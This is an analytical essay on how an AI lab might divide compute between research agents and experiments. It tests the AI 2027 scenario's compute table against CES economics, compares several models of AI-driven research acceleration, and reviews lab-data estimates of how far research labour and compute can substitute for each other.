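| Q1 2027 | 7 million | 6% | 14% | 30% | 27% | 20% | 30% |
| Q2 2027 | 9 million | 6% | 21% | 27% | 23% | 19% | 22% |
| Q3 2027 | 12 million | 6% | 28% | 22% | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Q4 2027 | 15 million | 6% | 35% | 20% | 22% | 13% | 15% |

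The last column is calculated from Dean's percentages. The table leaves out monitoring, which takes 2% to 4%. The final row is from the ending in which OpenBrain keeps racing its rivals.

For 2024, Dean imagines employees having early access to models such as o1 and o3. An average of 1,000 H100s would give each of 1,000 employees about 800,000 tokens a day, which seemed reasonable. But 1% of 250,000 H100s is 2,500, not 1,000. With 1,000 H100s, the 2024 inference share would be 9% instead of 20%.

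After that, K grows because each employee runs more copies and each copy does more computation per task. It reaches 6% of the total when the company pushes to automate research with compute-intensive models. Dean doesn't raise it further because a larger share would make research labour abundant and leave too little compute for experiments. In early 2027, 6% is already enough to run 300,000 copies that think about 20 times as fast as a person.

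### How well this fits the rule for complements

In AI 2027, the inference share rises until 2026 and then falls. The CES formula gives this pattern for complements when it includes human staff. With Cobb-Douglas the share would level off, and with substitutes it would keep rising.

If Dean's split were the best one, 1% more K would add two-thirds as much research as 1% more E in 2026, but only about a sixth as much by the end of 2027. Crowding out would also matter less over time, because moving all of the agents' chips to experiments would increase E by two-thirds in 2026 but by only 17% in the last quarter of 2027.

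The fall during 2027 is harder to justify than the general pattern. K/E drops from 6/14 to 6/35, so it ends the year at 0.4 times its starting value. Let g be the growth over the year in the work agents do per chip, and t the growth in their research taste. The formula then requires

(g/t)^(σ−1) = 0.4

Work per chip has to grow about 6 times as much as taste at σ = 0.5, 21 times as much at 0.7, and almost 100 times as much at 0.8. But OpenBrain's agents go from superhuman coders in the first half of the year to superhuman researchers in the third quarter and superintelligence in the fourth. Much of that change is presumably better judgement about which experiments to run, which raises t. If t grew as fast as g, the best inference share would stay at 30%.

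Dean's numbers fit the rule if agents mainly become cheaper and faster, but much less well if they mainly become wiser. I wouldn't infer a value of σ from the table, since Dean didn't use one to make it.

### Where the extra experiment compute comes from

In the scenario, OpenBrain's total compute grows 60-fold between 2024 and the last quarter of 2027, and the share going to experiments grows almost ninefold, so E grows 525-fold, from 10,000 to 5.25 million H100e. K grows 360-fold over the same period, from 2,500 to 900,000 H100e. Because both grow, OpenBrain never has to cut its experiments to run more agents.

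The shares for training runs and customers each fall by 20 percentage points, but both end up with far more chips because the total grows so much. Training goes from 100,000 to 3 million H100e, and customers from about 80,000 to almost 2 million. The number of chips for customers falls only in the last quarter of 2027, by about a tenth. Dean expects the company to delay releasing its best models because they are so useful for its own research.

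The company also does no large pretraining runs in 2027. It keeps post-training the large model it trained in 2026, which leaves most new chips free for other work. It adds 8 million H100e between the first and last quarters, with 53% of them going to experiments and 6% to agents. If the total had stayed at 7 million, the same change in percentages would have raised experiment compute 2.5-fold and left the agents' compute unchanged.

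With the new chips, experiment compute grows 5.4-fold during 2027. The progress multiplier, which measures how much faster research goes with AI help than without it, rises from 4 to 10, then 50, then 2,000, a 500-fold increase. If the pace without AI help stayed about the same, each H100e of experiment compute would have to yield over 90 times as much progress at the end of the year as at the start.

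Some of this could come from needing less compute to test an idea at a given level of capability, since Dean projects that the deployed models will shrink from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters over the year while becoming far more capable. The rest would have to come from choosing better experiments and learning more from them. Dean calls experiment compute an increasingly important bottleneck and limits K on that basis, but the scenario also requires AIs to get around most of that bottleneck within nine months, which is a much stronger assumption than any in the usage table.

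### The 2024 baseline

Dean labels the usage section exploratory and describes it as "a best guess not an informed forecast". He gives the sections on chip production and on who gets the chips a stronger label, "uncertain but informed". The usage figures for 2027 also depend on AI improving as quickly as it does in the scenario, so they are a poor guide to what a lab would do if progress were slower.

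Dean's figures for 2024 seem wrong at first, even though the year was over when Dean wrote. Dean gives training runs 40% of OpenAI's compute and experiments 4%, but Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 7%.

Most of this clash could be a matter of definition. Epoch AI counts only final runs, whereas Dean's category covers efforts to scale up to the next generation of models, and a lot of that work never leads to a release. The spending categories in the press reports behind Epoch AI's estimate look much more like Dean's:

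| Category in press reports | Share of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending | Nearest categories in Dean's forecast | Dean's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 44% | Training runs | 40% |
| Research | 29% | Synthetic data, experiments and agents | 25% |
| Inference | 26% | Customers | 33% |

The match is only suggestive, given Epoch AI's doubts about what OpenAI's separate training and research figures mean.

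The inference share depends heavily on the definition of E, though. Suppose final runs took 7% of OpenAI's compute, and the other 33 percentage points of Dean's training category went to trial runs and models that OpenAI shelved. Those runs count as experiments under the definition used here, so E would be 37% of the total in 2024, and the inference share would be under 3% instead of 20%.

Moving the same fraction of training into E in later years gives an inference share of 9% in 2026, 13% in early 2027 and 10% at the end of 2027. The share still rises and then falls, but only slightly in the second step. The same fraction may not apply in 2027, when almost all of OpenBrain's training is post-training of one large model. Still, most of the drop from 40% to 15% comes from how Dean separates training from experiments.

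Dean says the 40% is consistent with a pretraining run on 100,000 H100s for four months, plus reinforcement learning on another 100,000 for two and a half months. Together these would use 650,000 H100-months, or about 22% of what OpenAI's 250,000 H100s provide in a year. A 40% share would be 1.2 million H100-months.

Dean and Epoch AI also seem to disagree about how much compute OpenAI spent on reinforcement learning. Dean suggests that OpenAI could have spent around 10^26 operations on post-training GPT-4o, perhaps to make o1 and o3. Epoch AI's upper estimate for the o-series is 30% of the base model's training compute, which for GPT-4o would be at most 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

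### How the forecast for 2026 is holding up

Dean's forecasts of total compute have been fairly accurate so far. He predicted that the leading company would average 1 million H100e in 2025 and 4 million in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI went from 386,000 at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025, an average of about 900,000 if it grew at a constant rate. If OpenAI's compute triples or quadruples in 2026, its average for the year will be between 3.2 million and 3.8 million.

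Dean's forecast gives two figures for what the scenario's AI company spends on compute in 2026. The usage table lists $30 billion, and another table lists $40 billion. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion, which is more than either figure.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) also found that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training runs. The group's best guess was that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, though it was very unsure. It put progress across all the quantitative predictions for 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace. AI's effect on software research was behind schedule too, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

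The scenario's training runs look much larger than Anthropic's. OpenBrain finishes a run of 4 × 10^27 operations in February 2026 and starts one of 2 × 10^28 in April. Kaplan said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26, less than a fortieth of the smaller run. Because total compute is close to the forecast but final training runs are far below it, a real lab would have more compute left for experiments or customers than Dean's table allows.

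Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving customers, whereas Dean allocated 30% to customers. Dean's forecast of 28% for 2026 is closer to Anthropic's figure of less than a third.

The timing for K looks wrong, because agents seem to have arrived later and much more suddenly than Dean expected. Dean projected that agents would take 3% of all compute in 2025 and 4% in 2026. At OpenAI, coding inference was at most 1% of research compute at the start of 2026, before it rose 100-fold.

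It is harder to tell whether K has now passed Dean's 4%. Anthropic's figure for one week in July is that 12% of its R&D compute went to AI-driven work. If R&D took at least two-thirds of Anthropic's total compute, that would be at least 8% of the total, which is above the 6% at which OpenBrain stops. But the 12% may include experiments that agents launched.

OpenAI's usage figures suggest a lower number. OpenAI reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organization was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the 90th-percentile user more than $7,000. The average must be at least $940, since a tenth of the staff use $7,000 or more and the next 40% use at least $600. A lognormal distribution, a common choice for skewed data, would put the average at about $3,800.

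Over 250 working days, 1,000 researchers would therefore use between $240 million and $940 million of inference, or 0.5% to 2% of a $50 billion compute budget. API prices probably exceed what the tokens cost OpenAI, so the true share would be lower. Even at the higher figure, reaching Dean's 4% would take about 2,000 researchers. But usage was still rising quickly in August, so the share may be much higher by now.

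Some evidence supports Dean's view that experiments would absorb a growing amount of compute. OpenAI says the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, and that compute may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink. On 7 August, the company restricted where researchers could run its Astra model. GPU use for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week, but work on other models grew enough to offset about 85% of the drop. Researchers evidently had other uses ready for the chips, though nobody has shown that those uses were nearly as valuable as the work they replaced.

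### Other guesses, and objections to the scenario

Other public guesses about the ratio are even less formal. In a forum discussion in early 2025, one participant considered a lab whose AIs helped as much as making its researchers work ten times faster, and expected it to spend at least five times as much on experiments as on inference, potentially much more if long reasoning turned out not to matter. A ratio of five to one gives inference a 17% share. OpenBrain's ratio is 1.5 to one in 2026 and gets close to five to one only in the second half of 2027.

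The arithmetic in the same discussion implied a much lower share for inference. Fifty copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each active a quarter of the time, would generate about $400,000 of output tokens a year. Giving one researcher 2,000 GPUs for experiments would cost $35 million, so inference would be about 1% of the total. Current agents use far more inference. An OpenAI researcher uses $7,000 of it a day, or $1.75 million in a working year, which would be 5% of the total with the same 2,000 GPUs.

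A sceptic in the discussion raised the problem that automated researchers take compute away from experiments, and suggested that human engineers might be cheaper. The reply was that salaries also use money that could have paid for experiments. That argument holds for a lab that can rent more chips, but not for one whose chip supply is fixed over the next few months.

Critics of AI 2027 have focused more on its pace than on how it divides compute. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* gives the scenario's response to the concern that chips take too long to build. About half of AI scaling since 2020 has come from better algorithms, so ten times as much algorithmic progress would give roughly five times as much overall progress with no new chips. Sceptics reply that finding better algorithms also takes compute for experiments. Dean's table partly accounts for this by giving experiments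 more than a third of the company's compute, but most of the objection still applies to the 500-fold rise in the progress multiplier.

Some critics also doubted that investors would keep funding such rapid growth in R&D unless the labs became profitable. They argued that if spending stalled just before AI could automate coding, that milestone might slip by many years. OpenAI's commitment for 2026 suggests that money hasn't been the constraint so far. It is weaker evidence about 2027, when Dean projects that OpenBrain's quarterly compute bill will rise from $20 billion to $45 billion.

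The forecast also depends on chips becoming concentrated in a few companies. Dean expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, with a factor of 2.25 coming from growth in the world's stock of chips and 1.5 from a larger share of it. In the forecast, the combined share of the world's AI compute held by OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier AI efforts at Google and Meta rises from 21% at the end of 2024 to 65% at the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably still goes elsewhere, so the labs have room to expand, but they would have to outbid many other users. If the leading company's share stopped growing, its compute would grow only as fast as the world's stock, and it would have to divert more compute from training runs, synthetic data and service to customers to increase its experiments as much.

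## How do mathematical models of AI progress set the split?

Dean chose OpenBrain's split by judgement. Mathematical models of AI progress replace much of that judgement with equations, but none of the leading models calculates the best split between K and E. The AI Futures Model gives each use a fixed share of a lab's compute, and two simpler models leave out one of the uses. Epoch AI's GATE does optimise a split, but it divides the whole economy's compute between training AI and running AI workers. Cunningham and colleagues use shares of spending rather than shares of chips, and assume that labs have already chosen those shares well.

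These choices limit what a model can show. If the equations let a lab run agents without taking chips from experiments, the forecast can't show agents crowding out experiments, no matter how many agents the lab runs.

Most of the models share a core equation. Let S be software efficiency, R research effort, and β a measure of how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Software then improves at the rate

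dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

so its percentage growth rate is R/S^β. With β = 0.5, a lab whose software has become four times as efficient needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. With chips and staff fixed, progress accelerates only if better software raises R by more than that. The models differ mainly in what goes into R.

### Dividing the whole economy's compute

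Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) estimates the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three CES functions, for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, labour and effective compute, and compute replaces more of the labour as AI learns to do more tasks. The median estimates are 3.6 years for the transition and 2045 for full automation. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected, and with newer data his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

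In Davidson's model of software research, compute both automates research tasks and runs experiments. Davidson treats the split between these uses as an input instead of solving for the best one, so the model can show only the effects of a given split. The shares of the world's resources that go to AI follow assumed paths, which steepen after a "wake-up" date when investors notice AI's economic potential.

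Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models an imaginary planner who runs the world economy to maximise people's consumption over time. The planner divides effective compute between the largest training run and inference for the tasks that AI can do. More training lets AI do more kinds of task, and more inference puts more "digital workers" on the tasks it can already do. Each can partly replace the other. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained with 10^30 operations and given 100 times the usual inference is as capable as one trained with 10^31.

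Neither of these uses is K or E. Software research in GATE runs on money:

growth rate of S = θ × I^λ / S^φ

Here I is spending on software research, and θ, λ and φ are constants. The planner can pay for more research without taking chips from training or from the digital workers, so research cannot crowd out either use in the model. Epoch AI used total spending to avoid tracking human and AI labour separately, and suggests lowering λ to represent bottlenecks that depend on people. The developers of the AI Futures Model describe GATE as having separate automation and experiment compute, like Davidson's model, but GATE's published equations contain neither.

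GATE's best split also looks unlike any lab's. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) puts GATE's training share at 90% in both 2024 and 2025, compared with 40% in Dean's forecast, and suggests that the figure might include experiments. That is hard to reconcile with GATE's equations, in which all training compute adds to the largest run. In 2024, final training runs took about 7% of OpenAI's compute and all R&D took about 74%, so the 90% is much closer to the share for all R&D. Whether or not the figure includes experiments, it shouldn't guide a choice between them and agents.

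### Fixed shares in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, describes a single leading AI project and separates K from E. It divides the project's compute into fixed shares for training, experiments and automated coding. An Automated Coder's share is 5% by definition.

The calculation starts with coding, which the model splits into many tasks. The work done on each task is

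people + η × chips running agents

where η is the work an agent does per chip. It is zero until the AI is capable enough for the task, and then rises with effective compute. The model assigns people and agents to tasks in the way that yields the most coding, so it optimises how the project uses K but not how much K there is.

A CES function then combines the tasks into total coding labour, L. Its ρ is −2, which gives an elasticity of substitution of one third, so extra work on one task does little to make up for a shortage on another. Raising L to the power 0.5 accounts for the losses from working in parallel.

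Another CES function combines coding with experiment compute to give experiment throughput, X:

X = [w × (E^0.65)^ρ + (1 − w) × (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

Experiment compute, E, is raised to the power of 0.65, so it has diminishing returns, and doubling it multiplies the effective experiment input by only 1.57. The value of ρ, −0.155, is based partly on a survey of researchers and gives an elasticity of substitution, σ, of about 0.87. Because σ is slightly below 1, coding and experiments are mild complements, and even unlimited coding could raise throughput only up to a limit if experiment compute stayed fixed.

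Finally, research effort is throughput multiplied by research taste:

R = taste × X

Suppose L and E both start at 1, with equal weights chosen for illustration. Ten times as much coding labour raises throughput to 1.7, ten times as much experiment compute raises it to 2.0, and both together raise it to 3.8. A hundred times as much coding labour alone raises it to 2.9.

These equations also show why a fixed split is unlikely to keep the exchange rate between K and E at one. The developer who considered optimising the shares suspected this. In the following example, agents get 5% of the project's compute and experiments get 30%, again with equal weights. On the tasks they can do, agents do ten times as much work as the whole human staff.

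| Coding tasks that agents can do | Coding labour (people alone = 1) | Chips of E worth as much as one more chip of K |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 0.04 |
| 70% | 5.7 | 0.45 |
| 90% | 11 | 3.4 |
| 100% | 11 | 3.5 |

When agents can do only half of the tasks, progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. Another chip running agents adds almost nothing, so the lab should move chips to experiments. When agents can do 90% of the tasks, a chip running agents is worth more than three running experiments, and the lab should move chips to agents. Between these two cases, the value of an agent chip relative to an experiment chip rises about 80-fold, even though the split is the same in both.

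A suboptimal split lowers throughput much less than the exchange rates suggest. Dividing the same 35% of compute optimally would raise throughput by about 3% in the top row, with agents taking just under 2% of the project's compute, and by about 9% in the bottom row, with agents taking 12.5%. So the developers' decision not to optimise the split probably doesn't distort their forecasts much, at least while the best K stays within a few times the assumed one.

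A more serious omission is that K contributes only to coding. In the model, taste depends on how capable the AIs are and doesn't improve when more of them run or when they think for longer. *TasteVal* found signs that longer thinking does help, as the measured taste of Claude Opus 5.0 rose with the number of tokens it used across four levels of effort. If thinking improves the choice of experiments, an extra chip of K is worth more than the table shows.

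Taste matters because it drives the later stages of the forecast. Once AI has automated coding, further gains in coding add less and less because the project has limited compute for experiments. The fastest forecasts depend on what the developers call a taste-only singularity, in which each doubling of research speed comes sooner than the last through better taste alone. This happens in 38% of simulations with the parameters of Eli Lifland, one of the developers. In the median simulation, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste were improving.

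*TasteVal* replaced the developers' guess about taste with its own measurements. In the August 2026 parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the developers, taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. On *TasteVal*'s tasks, it has recently doubled every 4.6 points. Using the faster rate in his parameters raised the probability of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. This effect is far larger than that of the split between K and E in the example above. But the result relies on tasks that use a single H100 and give quick, clear feedback. It also assumes that AI improves at the same rate at choosing research problems, which *TasteVal* doesn't measure.

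The forecasting model behind AI 2027 had only labour as an input to software progress. The forecast for a superhuman coder has since moved from January 2027 to December 2031, and adding experiment compute to the model accounted for about a year of that nearly five-year delay. Lifland also points out that a project with vast amounts of AI labour could switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments. The equations leave this out, so experiment compute may be less of a constraint than they imply.

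### Models that leave out one of the uses

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa (2026), in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, gets by with eight. Kwa makes research effort a Cobb-Douglas function of labour and compute:

R = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ

L is now the number of human researchers, f the fraction of research tasks that AI can do, and C the lab's compute. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so if AI can do 90% of all tasks, people get through the remaining 10% ten times as fast. Kwa assumes that the automated tasks never delay the others, so total labour also rises tenfold.

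The exponents on labour (α) and compute (ζ) add up to between 0.8 and 1, and labour's share of that sum, α/(α + ζ), is between 0.12 and 0.35. Near the middle of those ranges, α is about 0.21 and ζ about 0.69. At those values, doubling compute raises research by 61%, and doubling labour raises it by 16%.

The model has no K because agents in it are always plentiful and use no compute. The same C runs the experiments, does the automated work and determines how capable the best AI is, as if every chip could do all three jobs at once.

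A model with a single C for compute leaves out the split between agents and experiments, which matters less if the shares stay constant. If agents took 20% of the chips, experiments would have 20% less compute and research would be about 14% slower. In Kwa's model, compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, which would make up a 20% loss in about three months. Changes in the shares matter more. In AI 2027, experiments go from 4% of OpenBrain's compute to 35%. With Kwa's exponents, that shift alone would multiply research effort by about 4.5.

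The assumption that automated work is never the bottleneck also implies a minimum amount of K. If people work on 1% of the tasks, agents have to put at least as much labour into each of the other 99%, or at least 99 times the work of the human staff in total. For 1,000 researchers, that is 99,000 workdays of AI labour a day. At Chan and colleagues' figure of half a million tokens per workday, about 33 of Dean's inference chips could supply it, or roughly 3,300 H100e. If a workday takes 24 million tokens, as AISI's results suggest, it needs about 160,000 H100e. A leading lab could easily spare the smaller amount, but the larger one would substantially reduce the compute left for its experiments. Both figures rise tenfold at 99.9% automation.

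Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032, and research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most simulations. Labour's share hardly affects the date because labour and compute both grow quickly.

The compute available per coder, counting people and AIs together, depends on how fast automation arrives. Suppose AI could do 40% of the tasks in January 2026 and can do 99% by January 2030. Automation multiplies labour by 60 and hiring multiplies it by almost nine, for a total of more than 500. Compute grows only about 35-fold to 45-fold in that time, so each coder has less than a tenth as much as before. If 99% automation takes until 2035, compute grows more than 1,000-fold, and compute per coder ends up close to where it started. Kwa found the same pattern across the simulations.

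Research can still advance when compute per coder falls. In the faster case, growth in labour multiplies research by about 3.7, and growth in compute multiplies it by 12 or 13. Labour has the smaller effect, despite growing far more, because its exponent is low. Kwa therefore also finds that compute comes to matter more relative to labour once diminishing returns are included.

The Cobb-Douglas form makes the forecast more optimistic than it would be under the AI Futures Model's form, which treats labour and compute as complements. With a labour share of 0.235 and no other diminishing returns, 100 times as much labour multiplies research by 2.95 under Cobb-Douglas and by 2.28 with ρ = −0.155. Kwa thinks the difference hardly matters, since the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10-fold to 100-fold over the period. The ratio can change much more in the AI Futures Model, where AI can take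 over coding completely.

Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out experiments, so research depends only on people and AI agents. With staff and chips fixed, an intelligence explosion can occur only if two returns both exceed one. The efficiency return is the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles. Tasks that only humans can do put a ceiling on research, and the capability return is the number of times that ceiling doubles when cumulative research doubles. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for the efficiency return and 3.45 for the capability return, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations.

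The efficiency return is so close to one that a shortage of experiments could easily push it below one. If experiments had 30% of the weight in a Cobb-Douglas function and their supply stayed fixed, both returns would fall by 30%, to 0.75 and 2.4, and the central case would no longer produce an explosion. If better software reduced the compute needed for experiments as fast as it reduced the compute needed for agents, the returns wouldn't fall at all. The 49% therefore concerns whether AI labour can replace human labour, and Tadepalli warns that it doesn't cover bottlenecks in experiment compute.

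### Spending shares and the condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues don't specify how people, K and E combine into research effort, because they doubt anyone knows the right formula. They use the cost-share rule to find each input's marginal effect, which is enough to work out whether progress would accelerate today.

Their condition follows one round of the feedback loop:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software on capability > 1

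The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. They use 6.5 for the last term, so doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 15% threshold follows because an extra point must raise research effort by at least 1/6.5 to produce another full point in the next round.

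Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point improvement in the best Claude model now raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. The researchers assume no gain when Claude Code came out in February 2025, and the best Claude model has since improved by 16 points. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that progress isn't yet accelerating on its own, although the effect of each point seems to be growing.

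The 15% threshold is uncertain because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, while Epoch AI's later estimate is about sixfold. With all else equal, sixfold progress would lower the threshold to 9.4%, barely above the current estimate. Tenfold progress, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, would lower it to 7.3%, and the same evidence would imply that AI progress is already accelerating by itself.

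K's share of spending provides another way to estimate the effect of capability. If γ stands for the 15% to 30% more K that an extra point is worth, research effort rises by

γ × K's share of spending

To produce the 9%, K would have to make up 29% to 58% of R&D spending. If its share is still small, say 5%, an extra point would add only about 1% to research effort.

Part of the gap comes from what the survey measured. Engineers reported on their own work, but labour is only one input to research. They were also using far more inference than in early 2025, so the fourfold gain combines better models with more K. The condition depends only on the effect of better models. Both problems make the 9% too high, which supports the conclusion that the loop is still too weak, unless algorithms are improving much faster than threefold a year.

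Better models also don't improve experiments in this calculation, because Cunningham and colleagues leave research taste to future work. *TasteVal* fills the gap. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, each point makes experiments 15.1% more productive, and the condition becomes

γ × K's share + 0.151 × share of spending on experiments that AI directs > 0.154

In a fully automated lab, where the two shares add up to 100%, the split hardly matters because an extra point makes experiments about 15% more productive and agents 15% to 30% more productive. The condition holds for almost any split if γ is above about 0.21, as it is in most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues give.

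The split matters a great deal while people still do some of the research, because in this calculation a better model doesn't make spending on people more productive. Suppose a third of spending goes to staff, 5% to K and 62% to experiments, all of which AI directs. Even with γ at 0.3, an extra point adds only about 11% to research effort. *TasteVal* finds that with a third of spending on staff, the loop can't sustain itself once experiments take more than about 30%.

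The result for a fully automated lab also depends on how fast taste improves. *TasteVal*'s 95% interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling. At 8.8 points, each point makes experiments only 7.9% more productive. Progress would then accelerate only if experiments took less than about two-thirds of spending, even with γ at 0.3. The slower taste improves, the more the outcome depends on whether the lab can spend its money on agents instead of experiments.

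All of this assumes a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a version in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips of both kinds. The part of the condition that covers this loop adds K and E together, so it depends on how much research the additional compute produces in total. They haven't yet estimated whether this larger loop would sustain itself.

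### The models side by side

| Model | What K does | What E does | How the model sets the split | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Automates research tasks | Contributes to software research | Assumed paths | 3.6 years from 20% to 100% automation |
| *GATE* | Absent, since research runs on money | Absent | Optimises training against AI workers in the economy | Training takes 90% of compute in 2024 and 2025 |
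| AI Futures Model | Runs automated coders | Combines with coding as a mild complement | Fixed shares, with 5% for an Automated Coder | Taste-only singularity in 38% of simulations, or 88% with *TasteVal*'s data |
| Kwa | Unlimited and free | Uses all of the lab's compute | No split | 99% automation in 2032 |
| Tadepalli | Runs automated researchers | Absent | No split, since all the chips in the model run agents | Intelligence explosion in 49% of simulations |
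| Cunningham and colleagues | Supplies AI labour, which improves with capability | Separate input, which doesn't improve with capability | Labs' own spending, assumed to be efficient | About 9% more research effort per point, against a threshold of 15% |
| *TasteVal*'s extension | As in Cunningham and colleagues | Becomes more productive as taste improves | Tests a range of splits | A fully automated lab accelerates at almost any split if γ is above 0.21 |

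## Can research labour stand in for experiments?

Every model of AI progress that includes both research labour and experiment compute has to assume a value for σ, the elasticity of substitution between them. The AI Futures Model uses about 0.87 and Kwa uses 1. Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate from data on AI labs, but two versions of their model gave incompatible results. σ was 2.58 in one, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes, and near zero in the other, which would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

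### What labs' purchases reveal

Suppose chips get cheaper while wages stay the same. A lab will buy more compute per researcher, and how much more depends on how easily compute can do a researcher's job. If a lab always picks the cheapest mix of staff and compute, the CES function implies

ln(E/H) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

where H is the number of staff. When labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, compute per researcher rises by σ%. Whitfill and Wu can therefore read σ off as the slope of a regression line. Each lab gets its own constant, so the slope comes from changes within labs over time, and permanent differences between labs don't affect it.

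The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. That makes 25 annual observations, but the regressions list 27. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include operations and product staff. Pay comes from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and otherwise from job adverts, salary websites and news reports. The price of compute is the rental price per operation on the chips each lab was probably using.

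Data on experiment compute was the hardest to find. Whitfill and Wu took Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train each lab's models and divided them by three, because OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every lab in every year.

The second version of the model starts from the idea that experiments have to keep up with the models they are meant to improve. If T is the compute a lab uses for training, the number of useful experiments it can run is x × E/T. Here x measures how far results carry over from small runs, so x is 1,000 if an experiment with a thousandth of the compute is informative enough. Replacing E with this number in the CES function adds a term to the regression:

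ln(E/H) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

As long as x doesn't change over time, its value only affects the constant.

### One lab, two answers

A made-up lab shows how the same data can support both results. Over several years, its wages stay level, the price of compute falls by 90%, its staff doubles, and its training and experiment compute both grow 1,000-fold.

In the first version, compute has become 10 times cheaper relative to labour, and compute per researcher has risen 500-fold. σ is therefore ln 500 / ln 10, or about 2.7. If σ were 1, compute per researcher would have risen only 10-fold.

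In the second version, the lab buys frontier-scale experiments. Each one needs 1,000 times as much compute, but the price per unit of compute is a tenth of what it was, so each experiment costs 100 times as much as before. The lab runs the same number of experiments with twice the staff, so experiments per researcher have only halved. If σ were 1, they would have fallen to a hundredth of their earlier level. σ is therefore ln 2 / ln 100, or 0.15.

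Either way, the lab's spending has shifted heavily from staff to compute. Economists interpret a shift towards an input as substitution if the input is getting cheaper, and as a sign that the buyer can't do without it if it is getting more expensive. The disagreement is therefore about whether experiments have been getting cheaper or more expensive, which can't be determined from wages and headcounts.

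Whitfill and Wu re-ran both versions on smaller samples and with different measurements. The standard errors in brackets also account for their uncertainty about the data, except in the last row, which has ordinary standard errors.

| Data used | Observations | σ, any compute counts | σ, experiments must match the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27 | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
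| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 27 | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages used in place of lab wages | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The model doesn't allow a negative σ, so the right-hand column is best read as "close to zero". With all the data, its 95% interval runs up to about 0.7. The left-hand column's interval is roughly 1.3 to 3.9.

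The evidence for strong substitution is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every case they tried, but in the fifth row, changing how compute prices are calculated lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1 and makes the inputs mild complements. The estimate from 2020 onwards, the period most like the present, is also too uncertain to distinguish from 1.

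The last row addresses a different problem. If researchers become better at using compute, labs may both raise their pay and buy them more chips, which would look like substitution in the regression. Whitfill and Wu therefore used local wages for skilled workers, which shouldn't depend on how productive each lab's own researchers are, and the results hardly changed.

### Weak points in the design

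The data cover only four labs, too few for standard errors grouped by lab to be reliable. DeepMind alone supplies about 40% of the observations. Almost everything in the data also trends in one direction, with compute getting cheaper and models getting larger, so their effects are hard to separate.

The assumed ratio of one to three weakens the frontier version most. If experiment compute is always a third of training compute, the number of frontier-scale experiments never changes, and the estimate of σ depends entirely on changes in headcount. The regression explains 98% of the variation in compute per employee, but such a close fit is almost guaranteed when training compute is on both sides of the equation.

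If the lab in the example actually ran 10 times as many frontier-scale experiments at the beginning, when frontier models were small, its experiment compute would have grown 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold. σ would then be 1.7 in the first version and 0.65 in the second. If it ran 50 times as many, σ would be exactly 1 in both. Better data on early experiments could therefore remove much of the disagreement or make it worse.

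A reader of an early version that Whitfill and Wu posted on a forum pointed out that Epoch AI's list of models implies OpenAI spent about $30 million on research compute over 2023 and 2024, but the company is known to have spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. The reply was that an undercount doesn't bias σ if it stays the same over time. That's true, but labs have published less and less about their models, so the undercount has probably grown.

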